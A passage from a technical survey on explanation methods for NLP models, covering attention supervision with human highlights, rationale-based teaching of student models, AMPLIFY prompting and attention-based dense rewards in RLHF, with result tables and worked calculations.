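The measure, AUC, may be as much at fault as SHAP. The film reviews average 489 tokens, of which people highlighted 33. If a review had 25 planted marks, all unhighlighted, and every one dropped from the top of the ranking to the bottom, AUC would rise by only 25/456, or 5.5 points. A partial shift away from punctuation would be hard to detect, because the other 431 unhighlighted tokens also count toward AUC. Ferreira and colleagues also measured agreement by AUC, so their test could miss a change in a few tokens too, though less easily, because SST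 sentences are short.

Attention losses may therefore change what a classifier relies on, in small ways that matter when the data contain a strong false cue. Two image studies support a version of this. In response to the result with random regions, *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) added losses that alter the model's input. These losses trained the model to answer correctly from the highlighted regions alone and to be uncertain when it saw only the rest. Together with two losses on gradient-based scores, they raised accuracy on unfamiliar data by up to 4.7 points, and random highlights did not produce the improvement. Across individual images, accuracy was higher where the model's explanations were both plausible and faithful, but not where they were only plausible.

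Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested the components separately. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and planted a shortcut, such as a coloured square that usually matched the label. Losses on the explanation raised its agreement with the outline of the clothing by up to 14 points on average, but they raised accuracy without the shortcut by at most 1.6 points. Training on copies that showed only the clothing raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers chose the loss weight that did best on the test images. A loss on explanations has little to correct if the classifier isn't making a particular mistake, and the gains came mainly where the shortcut was strong, which fits the result with planted punctuation.

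### Highlights that leave out useful words

The harm from forced agreement might also come from the highlights, since people mark enough to justify a label to another person and a classifier may need more. *What to Learn, and How* (Carton, Kanoria and Tan, 2021) measured this by giving a trained BERT classifier only the highlighted text. On MultiRC, a reading comprehension dataset, accuracy was 68% on full passages and 74% on the highlighted sentences with the question.

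That average doesn't show how often the highlights did harm. The classifier answered wrongly from the highlights in 26% of cases, and in 27% of those it had been right when it read the whole passage. These figures imply that the highlights corrected about 13% of all answers and turned about 7% from right to wrong.

Carton and colleagues found that deleting highlighted tokens at random reduced accuracy much more than adding the same number of irrelevant ones. Accuracy stayed above the full-text level until about 40% of the highlighted tokens were gone, but on FEVER and e-SNLI it fell below that level when fewer than 10% were missing.

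In one FEVER example, the claim is that Legendary Entertainment is a subsidiary of Warner Bros. The best evidence against it is the statement that the company belongs to the Wanda Group, but the human highlight leaves that statement out. A rationale loss such as absolute error would penalise a classifier as much for each token it uses from that statement as for each highlighted token it ignores.

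Carton and colleagues tried to correct for this in a select-then-predict model. Plain training on human highlights gave 67.0% on MultiRC, slightly below ordinary BERT's 68.1%. Their best version reached 71.2%. It penalised missed highlight tokens five times as heavily as wrongly selected ones, selected whole sentences, and marked the selected text instead of hiding the rest, so the predictor could still read everything. Recall of the human highlights rose from 53% to 78%. Some of the gain may be luck, because this version was the best of 72, but the heavier penalty on omissions also helped on MultiRC and FEVER in a regression over all the versions.

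Unexpectedly, ignoring the misleading highlights during training made no difference on MultiRC and lowered accuracy on the other two datasets, perhaps because it left fewer highlights to learn from.

Omitted words plausibly explain why F1 fell when Ferreira and colleagues forced rollout to match the highlights, since the classifier lost context it had been using. But Carton and colleagues had no sentiment data, and they point out that sentiment is often scattered through a text, so highlights may contain a lot of repetition, in which case missing words should matter less. Omissions also can't explain why random tokens help, because random tokens leave out nearly all the useful words.

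### An experiment to separate the explanations

For ordinary datasets, noise is the best-supported explanation of the gains from supervising attention. The results with planted punctuation show that human highlights can do more when the classifier has a strong false cue to unlearn. Words missing from the highlights may limit how strongly attention can be usefully supervised. Measuring each effect would require an experiment that varies the highlights and tests behaviour directly in the same classifiers.

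An experiment could start with reviews that contain a planted cue and train classifiers on three kinds of target: the human highlights, the same number of random tokens, and the human highlights with the missing context added. The added context would be the words a classifier needs, besides the highlight, to predict the label without the rest of the review. That classifier would first be trained on shortened texts so that these inputs resemble its training data. All conditions would need the same learning rate and at least 15 runs.

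Dembinsky and colleagues have a suitable measure of behaviour for images, which would work equally well for text:

preference for real evidence = accuracy on real evidence alone − accuracy on the shortcut alone

If noise were the whole explanation, human and random targets would change this preference equally, and a regulariser that used no highlights would do as well as either. If human highlights caused a real shift, they would raise the preference more than random tokens did, whether or not DecompX or SHAP detected it. If omissions in the highlights caused the loss of accuracy, completing the highlights would reverse it.

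The experiment should include the rollout constraint, because it changes what other extractors find. Ferreira and colleagues applied it only with human highlights. Applying it with random tokens would show how much of the fall in F1 comes from the choice of words and how much from forcing the network to spread its reliance over any fixed set of words.

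## Machine rationales as training signals for another model

Human highlights show which words a person would use to justify a label, but a classifier may need different words. A machine rationale comes from a model that has already learned the task, so it might be more useful than human highlights for training a second model. Researchers can also compare extractors by how much their rationales improve the second model.

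### Simulation accuracy for seven extractors

Pruthi and colleagues used a BERT classifier for IMDb film reviews as the teacher. It labelled 93.5% of its test reviews correctly. They used seven extractors to mark the top 10% of tokens in each review. They then trained students on the teacher's labels and the marked tokens, and tested the students on new reviews without marks.

Some students learned from the marks through an attention loss, the KL divergence between an even split over the marked tokens and the student's attention. If an extractor marks "superb" and "moved", each has a target weight of 0.5. If the student's attention weights on them are 0.2 and 0.1, the loss is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.26. Raising the weights to 0.4 and 0.3 reduces it to 0.37. Other students predicted the marks as a second task, which could improve the vectors in the shared encoder.

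The three controls were no marks, random marks, and a code that marked the first 10% of tokens when the teacher's label was positive and the next 10% when it was negative. The table gives simulation accuracy in per cent, with the number of training reviews in the headings. The last column averages the published ranks, from 1 to 10, over all seven combinations of student and training method.

| Marks | BERT-base, attention loss, 2,000 | BERT-base, second task, 8,000 | BERT-large, attention loss, 2,000 | BiLSTM with attention, attention loss, 2,000 | BiLSTM without attention, second task, 4,000 | Average rank |
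|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6 | 94.9 | 93.0 | 82.1 | 71.1 | 8.1 |
| Random | 92.4 | 94.5 | 93.1 | 82.2 | 75.8 | 7.4 |
| Code for the label | 88.3 | 93.8 | 92.7 | 72.4 | 77.4 | 9.2 |
| LIME | 92.6 | 95.0 | 93.1 | 83.7 | 77.1 | 5.7 |
| Gradient norm | 92.4 | 94.2 | 93.1 | 83.9 | 77.3 | 5.9 |
| Gradient times input | 92.2 | 94.5 | 93.7 | 83.8 | 77.0 | 6.3 |
| DeepLIFT | 93.4 | 94.1 | 94.2 | 83.5 | 74.8 | 5.3 |
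| Layer conductance | 93.5 | 94.7 | 94.1 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 3.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 93.6 | 95.2 | 94.4 | 85.5 | 78.8 | 2.5 |
| Attention | 95.2 | 96.6 | 95.4 | 84.6 | 78.1 | 1.4 |

Attention raised the accuracy of BERT students by 1.4 to 2.6 points over training without marks, and integrated gradients ranked second overall. Pruthi and colleagues describe plain gradients and LIME as the least effective extractors. Gradient times input belongs in the same group, because it has the worst average rank of the seven, although the three are close, and it changed BERT students' accuracy by −0.4 to 0.8 points.

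The BiLSTM without attention seems to benefit most, since attention rationales raised its accuracy by 7 points with 4,000 reviews. But random marks raised it by 4.7 points and the code by 6.3, so most of the gain came from having any second task. With BERT students, random marks never changed accuracy by more than 0.9 points, so the benefit of attention rationales there depended on which tokens they marked.

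A student can also agree with the teacher more often by getting better at the task. One that labelled every review correctly would agree with this teacher about 93.5% of the time. The BERT-base student that reached 96.6% agreement must therefore have copied the teacher's mistakes on at least 3.1% of the reviews, and the student without marks, which reached 94.9%, on at least 1.4%. Measuring agreement separately on the reviews that the teacher got wrong would show how much students learned from the marks about this particular teacher.

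### Does the test favour attention?

Attention's lead over integrated gradients did not shrink when students learned the marks as a second task instead of through an attention loss. It should have shrunk if the attention loss, which trains the student's attention, favored rationales that come from attention. With BERT-base, attention led by 1.3 and 1.6 points under the attention loss (1,000 and 2,000 reviews), and by 1.5 and 1.4 points with the second task (4,000 and 8,000 reviews). With the BiLSTM that has an attention layer, integrated gradients beat attention by 0.9 points under the attention loss with 2,000 reviews, the opposite of what this bias would produce.

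The teacher's attention may also be unusually easy for the BERT-base students to learn, because they started from the same pretrained network as the teacher, and this bias is harder to rule out. Attention's lead over integrated gradients was largest with BERT-base and smaller with BERT-large (0.6 to 1.0 points), and it ranged from −0.9 to 1.0 points with the two BiLSTMs. For a student unlike the teacher, integrated gradients, layer conductance and attention seem about equally useful.

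The rankings depend somewhat on the student. Rankings from different combinations of student and training method had an average Kendall's τ of 0.52. For BERT-large and the BiLSTM without attention, when both learned the marks as a second task, it was only 0.28. Changing the settings of a single type of student mattered much less, with a τ of 0.95. The number of marked tokens didn't matter much either. Attention did best with BERT-base whether the extractors marked 5%, 10%, 20% or 40% of the tokens. Under the attention loss, gradient times input gave between 92.2% and 92.8%, compared with 92.6% without marks.

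### Faithful rationales that teach little

Pruthi and colleagues also ran deletion tests on the same teacher. The next table shows the results alongside the average ranks from the teaching experiments.

| Extractor | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Average teaching rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.32 | 0.06 | 5.7 |
| Attention | 0.28 | 0.11 | 1.4 |
| Layer conductance | 0.24 | 0.11 | 3.2 |
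| Integrated gradients | 0.17 | 0.13 | 2.5 |
| Gradient norm | 0.11 | 0.25 | 5.9 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.06 | 0.39 | 5.3 |
| Gradient times input | 0.06 | 0.33 | 6.3 |
| Random | 0.04 | 0.29 | 7.4 |

Apart from LIME, the extractors that did well in the deletion tests mostly also produced rationales that were useful for training another model. Gradient times input did badly in both respects, and its sufficiency was worse than that of random tokens. Attention beat the gradient norm by a wide margin on comprehensiveness, contrary to the pattern on ERASER and in the language models that Fayyaz and colleagues tested.

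LIME scored best in the deletion tests, which favour it here as they did on ERASER, but the student model learned little from its rationales. LIME fits a new model to each review, using only about twice as many altered copies as the review has tokens, so the rationales may be too noisy for a student to learn from.

Even a perfectly faithful rationale may teach a student little if the reason it identifies is rare. Suppose the teacher relied on Ellen Marsh's name in five reviews out of 8,000. Marking the name would be valuable to an auditor but would hardly change the student's accuracy on other reviews. Extractors score well on simulation accuracy by finding reasons that recur and that a student can learn from the marks.

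The results don't carry over to people. Pruthi and colleagues showed 30 crowdworkers 40 reviews with the teacher's labels and highlights, then asked them to guess its labels on 20 new reviews. The workers were right 69% of the time after seeing attention highlights, 68% after LIME highlights and 75% after random highlights, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The teacher had mislabelled half of the reviews, which made the task much harder than the machine students' task.

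### Learning which attention heads teach best

If rationales differ in how well they teach, an extractor can be trained to teach better. Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Scaffold*, do this by learning how much weight to give each attention head. Their method, SMaT, leaves the teacher unchanged and calculates

rationale = softmax over tokens of (sum over heads of head weight × average query–key score)

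The average is over all positions that attend to a token, and it uses the scores from before the teacher's own softmax. The head weights are the same for every text. Sparsemax makes these weights add to one and sets many of them to exactly zero. For example, it turns the values 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1 into weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, where an ordinary softmax would give 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18.

The training has two levels:

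inner level: choose the student's parameters to minimise simulation loss + β × rationale loss

outer level: choose the head weights to minimise the trained student's simulation loss on other texts

The simulation loss penalises differences between the student's predictions and the teacher's, and the rationale loss penalises differences between their attention rationales. The outer level has no rationale loss and adjusts the head weights only according to how well the student predicts the teacher's outputs after learning from the rationales.

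For example, suppose a student has a single parameter, currently 0. The rationale pulls it towards 1, and one training step moves it a tenth of the way, to 0.1. If the student would match the teacher best at 0.5, its squared error is (0.1 − 0.5)² = 0.16. If the rationale had pulled towards 1.2 instead, the step would have ended at 0.12 and the error would have been 0.144, so the outer level changes the rationale in that direction. Training a new student to completion before every adjustment would take far too much computation, so SMaT alternates between single steps for the student and for the head weights, without restarting the student.

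Fernandes and colleagues tested this on IMDb with a small ELECTRA model, a Transformer with 48 attention heads. The table gives the median simulation accuracy of five students.

| Extractor | 500 reviews | 1,000 reviews | 2,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 83.4% | 84.8% |
| Gradient norm | 81.7% | 83.0% | 84.8% |
| Gradient times input | 84.8% | 81.2% | 83.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 83.0% | 81.8% | 84.2% |
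| Attention, all layers | 83.0% | 85.7% | 90.1% |
| Attention, last layer | 80.9% | 83.2% | 91.5% |
| Attention, learned head weights | 91.5% | 92.6% | 92.8% |

Learned head weights made 500 reviews as useful as 2,000 with the best fixed extractor. Gradient times input and integrated gradients both helped with 500 reviews but lowered accuracy with more, although integrated gradients had been the second-best extractor in the earlier experiments.

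The gradient methods were at a disadvantage here. Every student learned through its attention, and there was no second-task version to check for bias. Fernandes and colleagues also turned the raw gradient scores into targets with a softmax instead of marking the top tokens, which they suggest may explain the difference from the earlier results. If the raw scores are small, a softmax nearly erases the differences between them. Scores of 0.02, 0.01 and −0.01 become 0.338, 0.334 and 0.328, so the student learns almost nothing about which token matters.

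Learned weights had a much smaller advantage on other tasks. For image classification, they beat a plain average over all heads by at most 0.6 points. For predicting translation quality, the gradient norm worked about as well as learned weights. With 8,400 examples, the correlation between student and teacher was 0.864 with the gradient norm, 0.856 with learned weights, 0.789 without rationales and 0.714 with gradient times input. Gradients can therefore help train a student through an attention loss, but the result depends heavily on how the extractor reduces each gradient to one number.

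### Whether a rationale that teaches well is still faithful

SMaT builds its rationales from the teacher's own attention scores, using head weights that are the same for every text. This limits how far the rationales can drift from the teacher and leaves the extractor little room to encode individual answers in them. Such a code would also be of little use, because the student gets no rationales at test time.

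SMaT's training loss doesn't measure whether the marked words influenced the teacher. For example, one attention head may always attend to sentiment words because BERT-like models learn to do so in pretraining, without labels. Its scores could help a student learn sentiment analysis even if the teacher's output layer didn't use that head. SMaT also ignores the value vectors, as other attention rationales do.

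On film reviews with human highlights, the learned rationales had an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.68 for the average over all heads, 0.65 for the gradient norm and 0.51 for gradient times input. The single best head, chosen using the human highlights, had an AUC of 0.75. Teaching favoured heads that mark the words people would mark, which is evidence of plausibility. Fernandes and colleagues warn against judging explanations by simulation accuracy alone.

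AT2, the extractor from *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, also learns a weight for each head, but it fits these weights to the effects of removing parts of the input. Training both kinds of weights on one model and comparing which heads they pick out would directly test whether the rationales that teach best also predict what the model depends on.

### Attributions in prompts

Large language models can also use rationales from examples in the prompt, without being trained on them. *Post Hoc Explanations of Language Models Can Improve Language Models* (Krishna, Ma and colleagues, 2023) introduced AMPLIFY, which uses a small model such as GPT-2 to score the words in a few example questions. It then adds a sentence to each example saying that the five highest-scoring words are important clues to the correct answer, and puts these examples before a new question in the prompt of a much larger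 model.

Over seven tasks, AMPLIFY raised GPT-3's average accuracy from 56.8% to 67.2% and GPT-3.5's from 60.8% to 72.7%. In the comparison of extractors, gradient times input gave 67.0% with GPT-3 and 72.5% with GPT-3.5, while the gradient norm gave 64.9% and 68.6%. In most tests on BERT, the gradient norm did better than gradient times input.

These gains don't show that the large models learned from faithful rationales. The scores explain GPT-2's predictions, and rationales from a GPT-2 that had not been trained on the tasks still gave accuracies of 62.2% and 65.4%. The choice of examples mattered more than the choice of extractor. AMPLIFY picks questions that the large model got wrong and on which the small model was confidently wrong. With randomly chosen questions and the same kind of keywords, accuracy was 59.3% and 62.0%. Choosing the examples with the most faithful rationales gave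 64.3% and 69.7%, below AMPLIFY's usual selection. Krishna and colleagues do not report results for the selected examples without keywords, so the contribution of the keywords is unclear.

*Self-AMPLIFY* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2024) makes a fairer comparison by using the same examples with and without rationales. The attribution scores come from the same model that answers the questions. Across ten combinations of dataset and selection rule, Mistral-7B averaged 53.5% without rationales, 61.1% with keywords from DeepLIFT, and 65.4% with explanations it wrote after seeing the correct answer. These are single runs, and some of the test sets have fewer than 40 questions.

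Bhan and colleagues then repeated the keyword experiments ten times. Average accuracy was 57.5% with keywords from Kernel SHAP, 57.7% with DeepLIFT, 57.6% when the model named the keywords itself, and 54.6% with random words. The three methods differed by at most 0.2 points, and all beat random words by about three points. A prompt may only need to point the model towards relevant words, which several extractors can do equally well.

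### Gains that students did not retain

A rationale that helps a model when it is in the prompt may be useless as training data. Hong and Roth (2026) tested the same rationales both ways in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. Three language models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, answered questions about Wikipedia passages. An extractor based on Shapley values found the sentence or word that most influenced each answer, and a template introduced it with a phrase such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences".

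In the prompt test, a judge (GPT-5-mini) predicted, with and without this statement, how the same model would answer another question about the passage. In the training test, a three-billion-parameter student learned to imitate the model's answers, and one version also learned to write the explanation. The table gives the percentage-point change in exact matches for the two models with the clearest contrast.

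| Explanation | Llama-3, judge | Llama-3, student | Mistral, judge | Mistral, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentence | 16.9 | −1.0 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Top word | −0.3 | −0.8 | −1.1 | 0.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning by the model | 24.0 | 15.3 | 18.4 | 3.3 |

The top sentence greatly helped the judge but did not noticeably help the students. For the third model, Qwen2.5, it raised the judge's score by 14.7 points and the student's by 0.2. The step-by-step reasoning that the models wrote before answering still helped after training, though much less for Mistral than for Llama-3.

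The difference may arise because the judge's prompt contained both questions and the model's first answer, but not the passage. A sentence quoted from the passage therefore gave the judge information it lacked, and sometimes perhaps the answer to the second question. The students had the whole passage, so the quoted sentence added no information about its content. A random sentence raised the judge's score for Llama-3 by 4.5 points, which supports this explanation, although the top sentence raised it much more.

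Hong and Roth left out gradients and attention because these methods lack standard implementations for generative models and because researchers still dispute whether attention is faithful. Their results therefore don't contradict the gains that BERT students made from attention. The training also differed, since Hong and Roth's students learned to write out a quoted sentence, which is a separate skill from answering, whereas an attention loss acts directly on how the student processes the text.

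### Spreading a reward over tokens

Attention and attribution scores can also help to train language models that write. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns to predict which responses people prefer, and its scores then train the model that writes the responses. The reward model usually gives one score for a whole response, so the writing model gets no information about which of several hundred tokens earned it. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide the score according to the reward model's final-layer attention, averaged over heads:

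reward for token t = attention share of t × score of the whole response

If a four-token response scores 2.0 and the attention shares are 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the tokens receive 0.2, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2. Chan, Sun and colleagues prove that a writing model that is optimal for the divided rewards is also optimal for the original ones, roughly because the shares add up to one, so every response keeps its total. The same reasoning would apply to equal or random shares. Bad shares therefore can't change the goal, but the proof doesn't show that attention identifies the tokens responsible for the score.

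The comparison with equal shares is therefore the most informative one. The table gives the average reward during training.

| Task | Whole reward at the end | Equal shares | Attention shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews (GPT-2) | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries (GPT-J) | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue (OpenLLaMA) | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

In dialogue, splitting the reward equally among tokens produced 0.66 of the 0.77-point gain, so weighting tokens by attention added little. Attention mattered more for film reviews, where an equal split lowered the reward. For those reviews, using attention from the writing model instead of the reward model did about as well as giving the whole reward at the end. The benefit therefore seems to depend on using attention from the model that produced the score.

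Attention shares are never negative, so in a response with one helpful and one harmful sentence, the tokens in both sentences get rewards with the same sign. Chan, Sun and colleagues suggest that a signed method such as DeepLIFT could do better but would require more computation.

*Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares attention with SHAP and LIME scores from the reward model. The table shows the average reward on test prompts, then the share of responses that GPT-4 Turbo preferred to the model's responses before reinforcement learning. Different models were used for HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences, and UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI preferences.

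| How the reward is divided | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Whole reward at the end | 5.94 / 48.7% | 4.35 / 57.6% |
| Attention | 6.24 / 51.4% | 4.42 / 61.4% |
| SHAP | 5.91 / 54.0% | 4.46 / 53.8% |
| LIME | 5.86 / 54.4% | 4.46 / 59.2% |
| SHAP and LIME, tuned | 6.58 / 56.3% | 4.51 / 64.8% |
| SHAP, LIME and attention, tuned | 5.74 / 51.0% | 4.44 / 59.6% |

Attention had a higher reward than SHAP and LIME on HH-RLHF but a lower preference rate. On UltraFeedback, it had a lower reward but a higher preference rate. The tuned versions used a search over 25 settings to choose how much of the reward each method distributed. SHAP and LIME together did best on three of the four measures, while tuned LIME alone had the highest preference rate on HH-RLHF, at 57.6%. Adding attention to SHAP and LIME made all four results worse. Attention may have given misleading credit, or 25 settings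 may have been too few to tune the extra weight well.

These results don't test the advantage of signed scores. Koo and colleagues pass the SHAP and LIME scores through a softmax before dividing the reward, so a token that lowered the reward gets a small positive share instead of a penalty. Their comparison also leaves out equal shares, which had accounted for most of the gain in dialogue. Other work, including *RED* (2024), also divides rewards over tokens. Choosing between extractors for this purpose would require a comparison that keeps the signs and includes equal and random shares.
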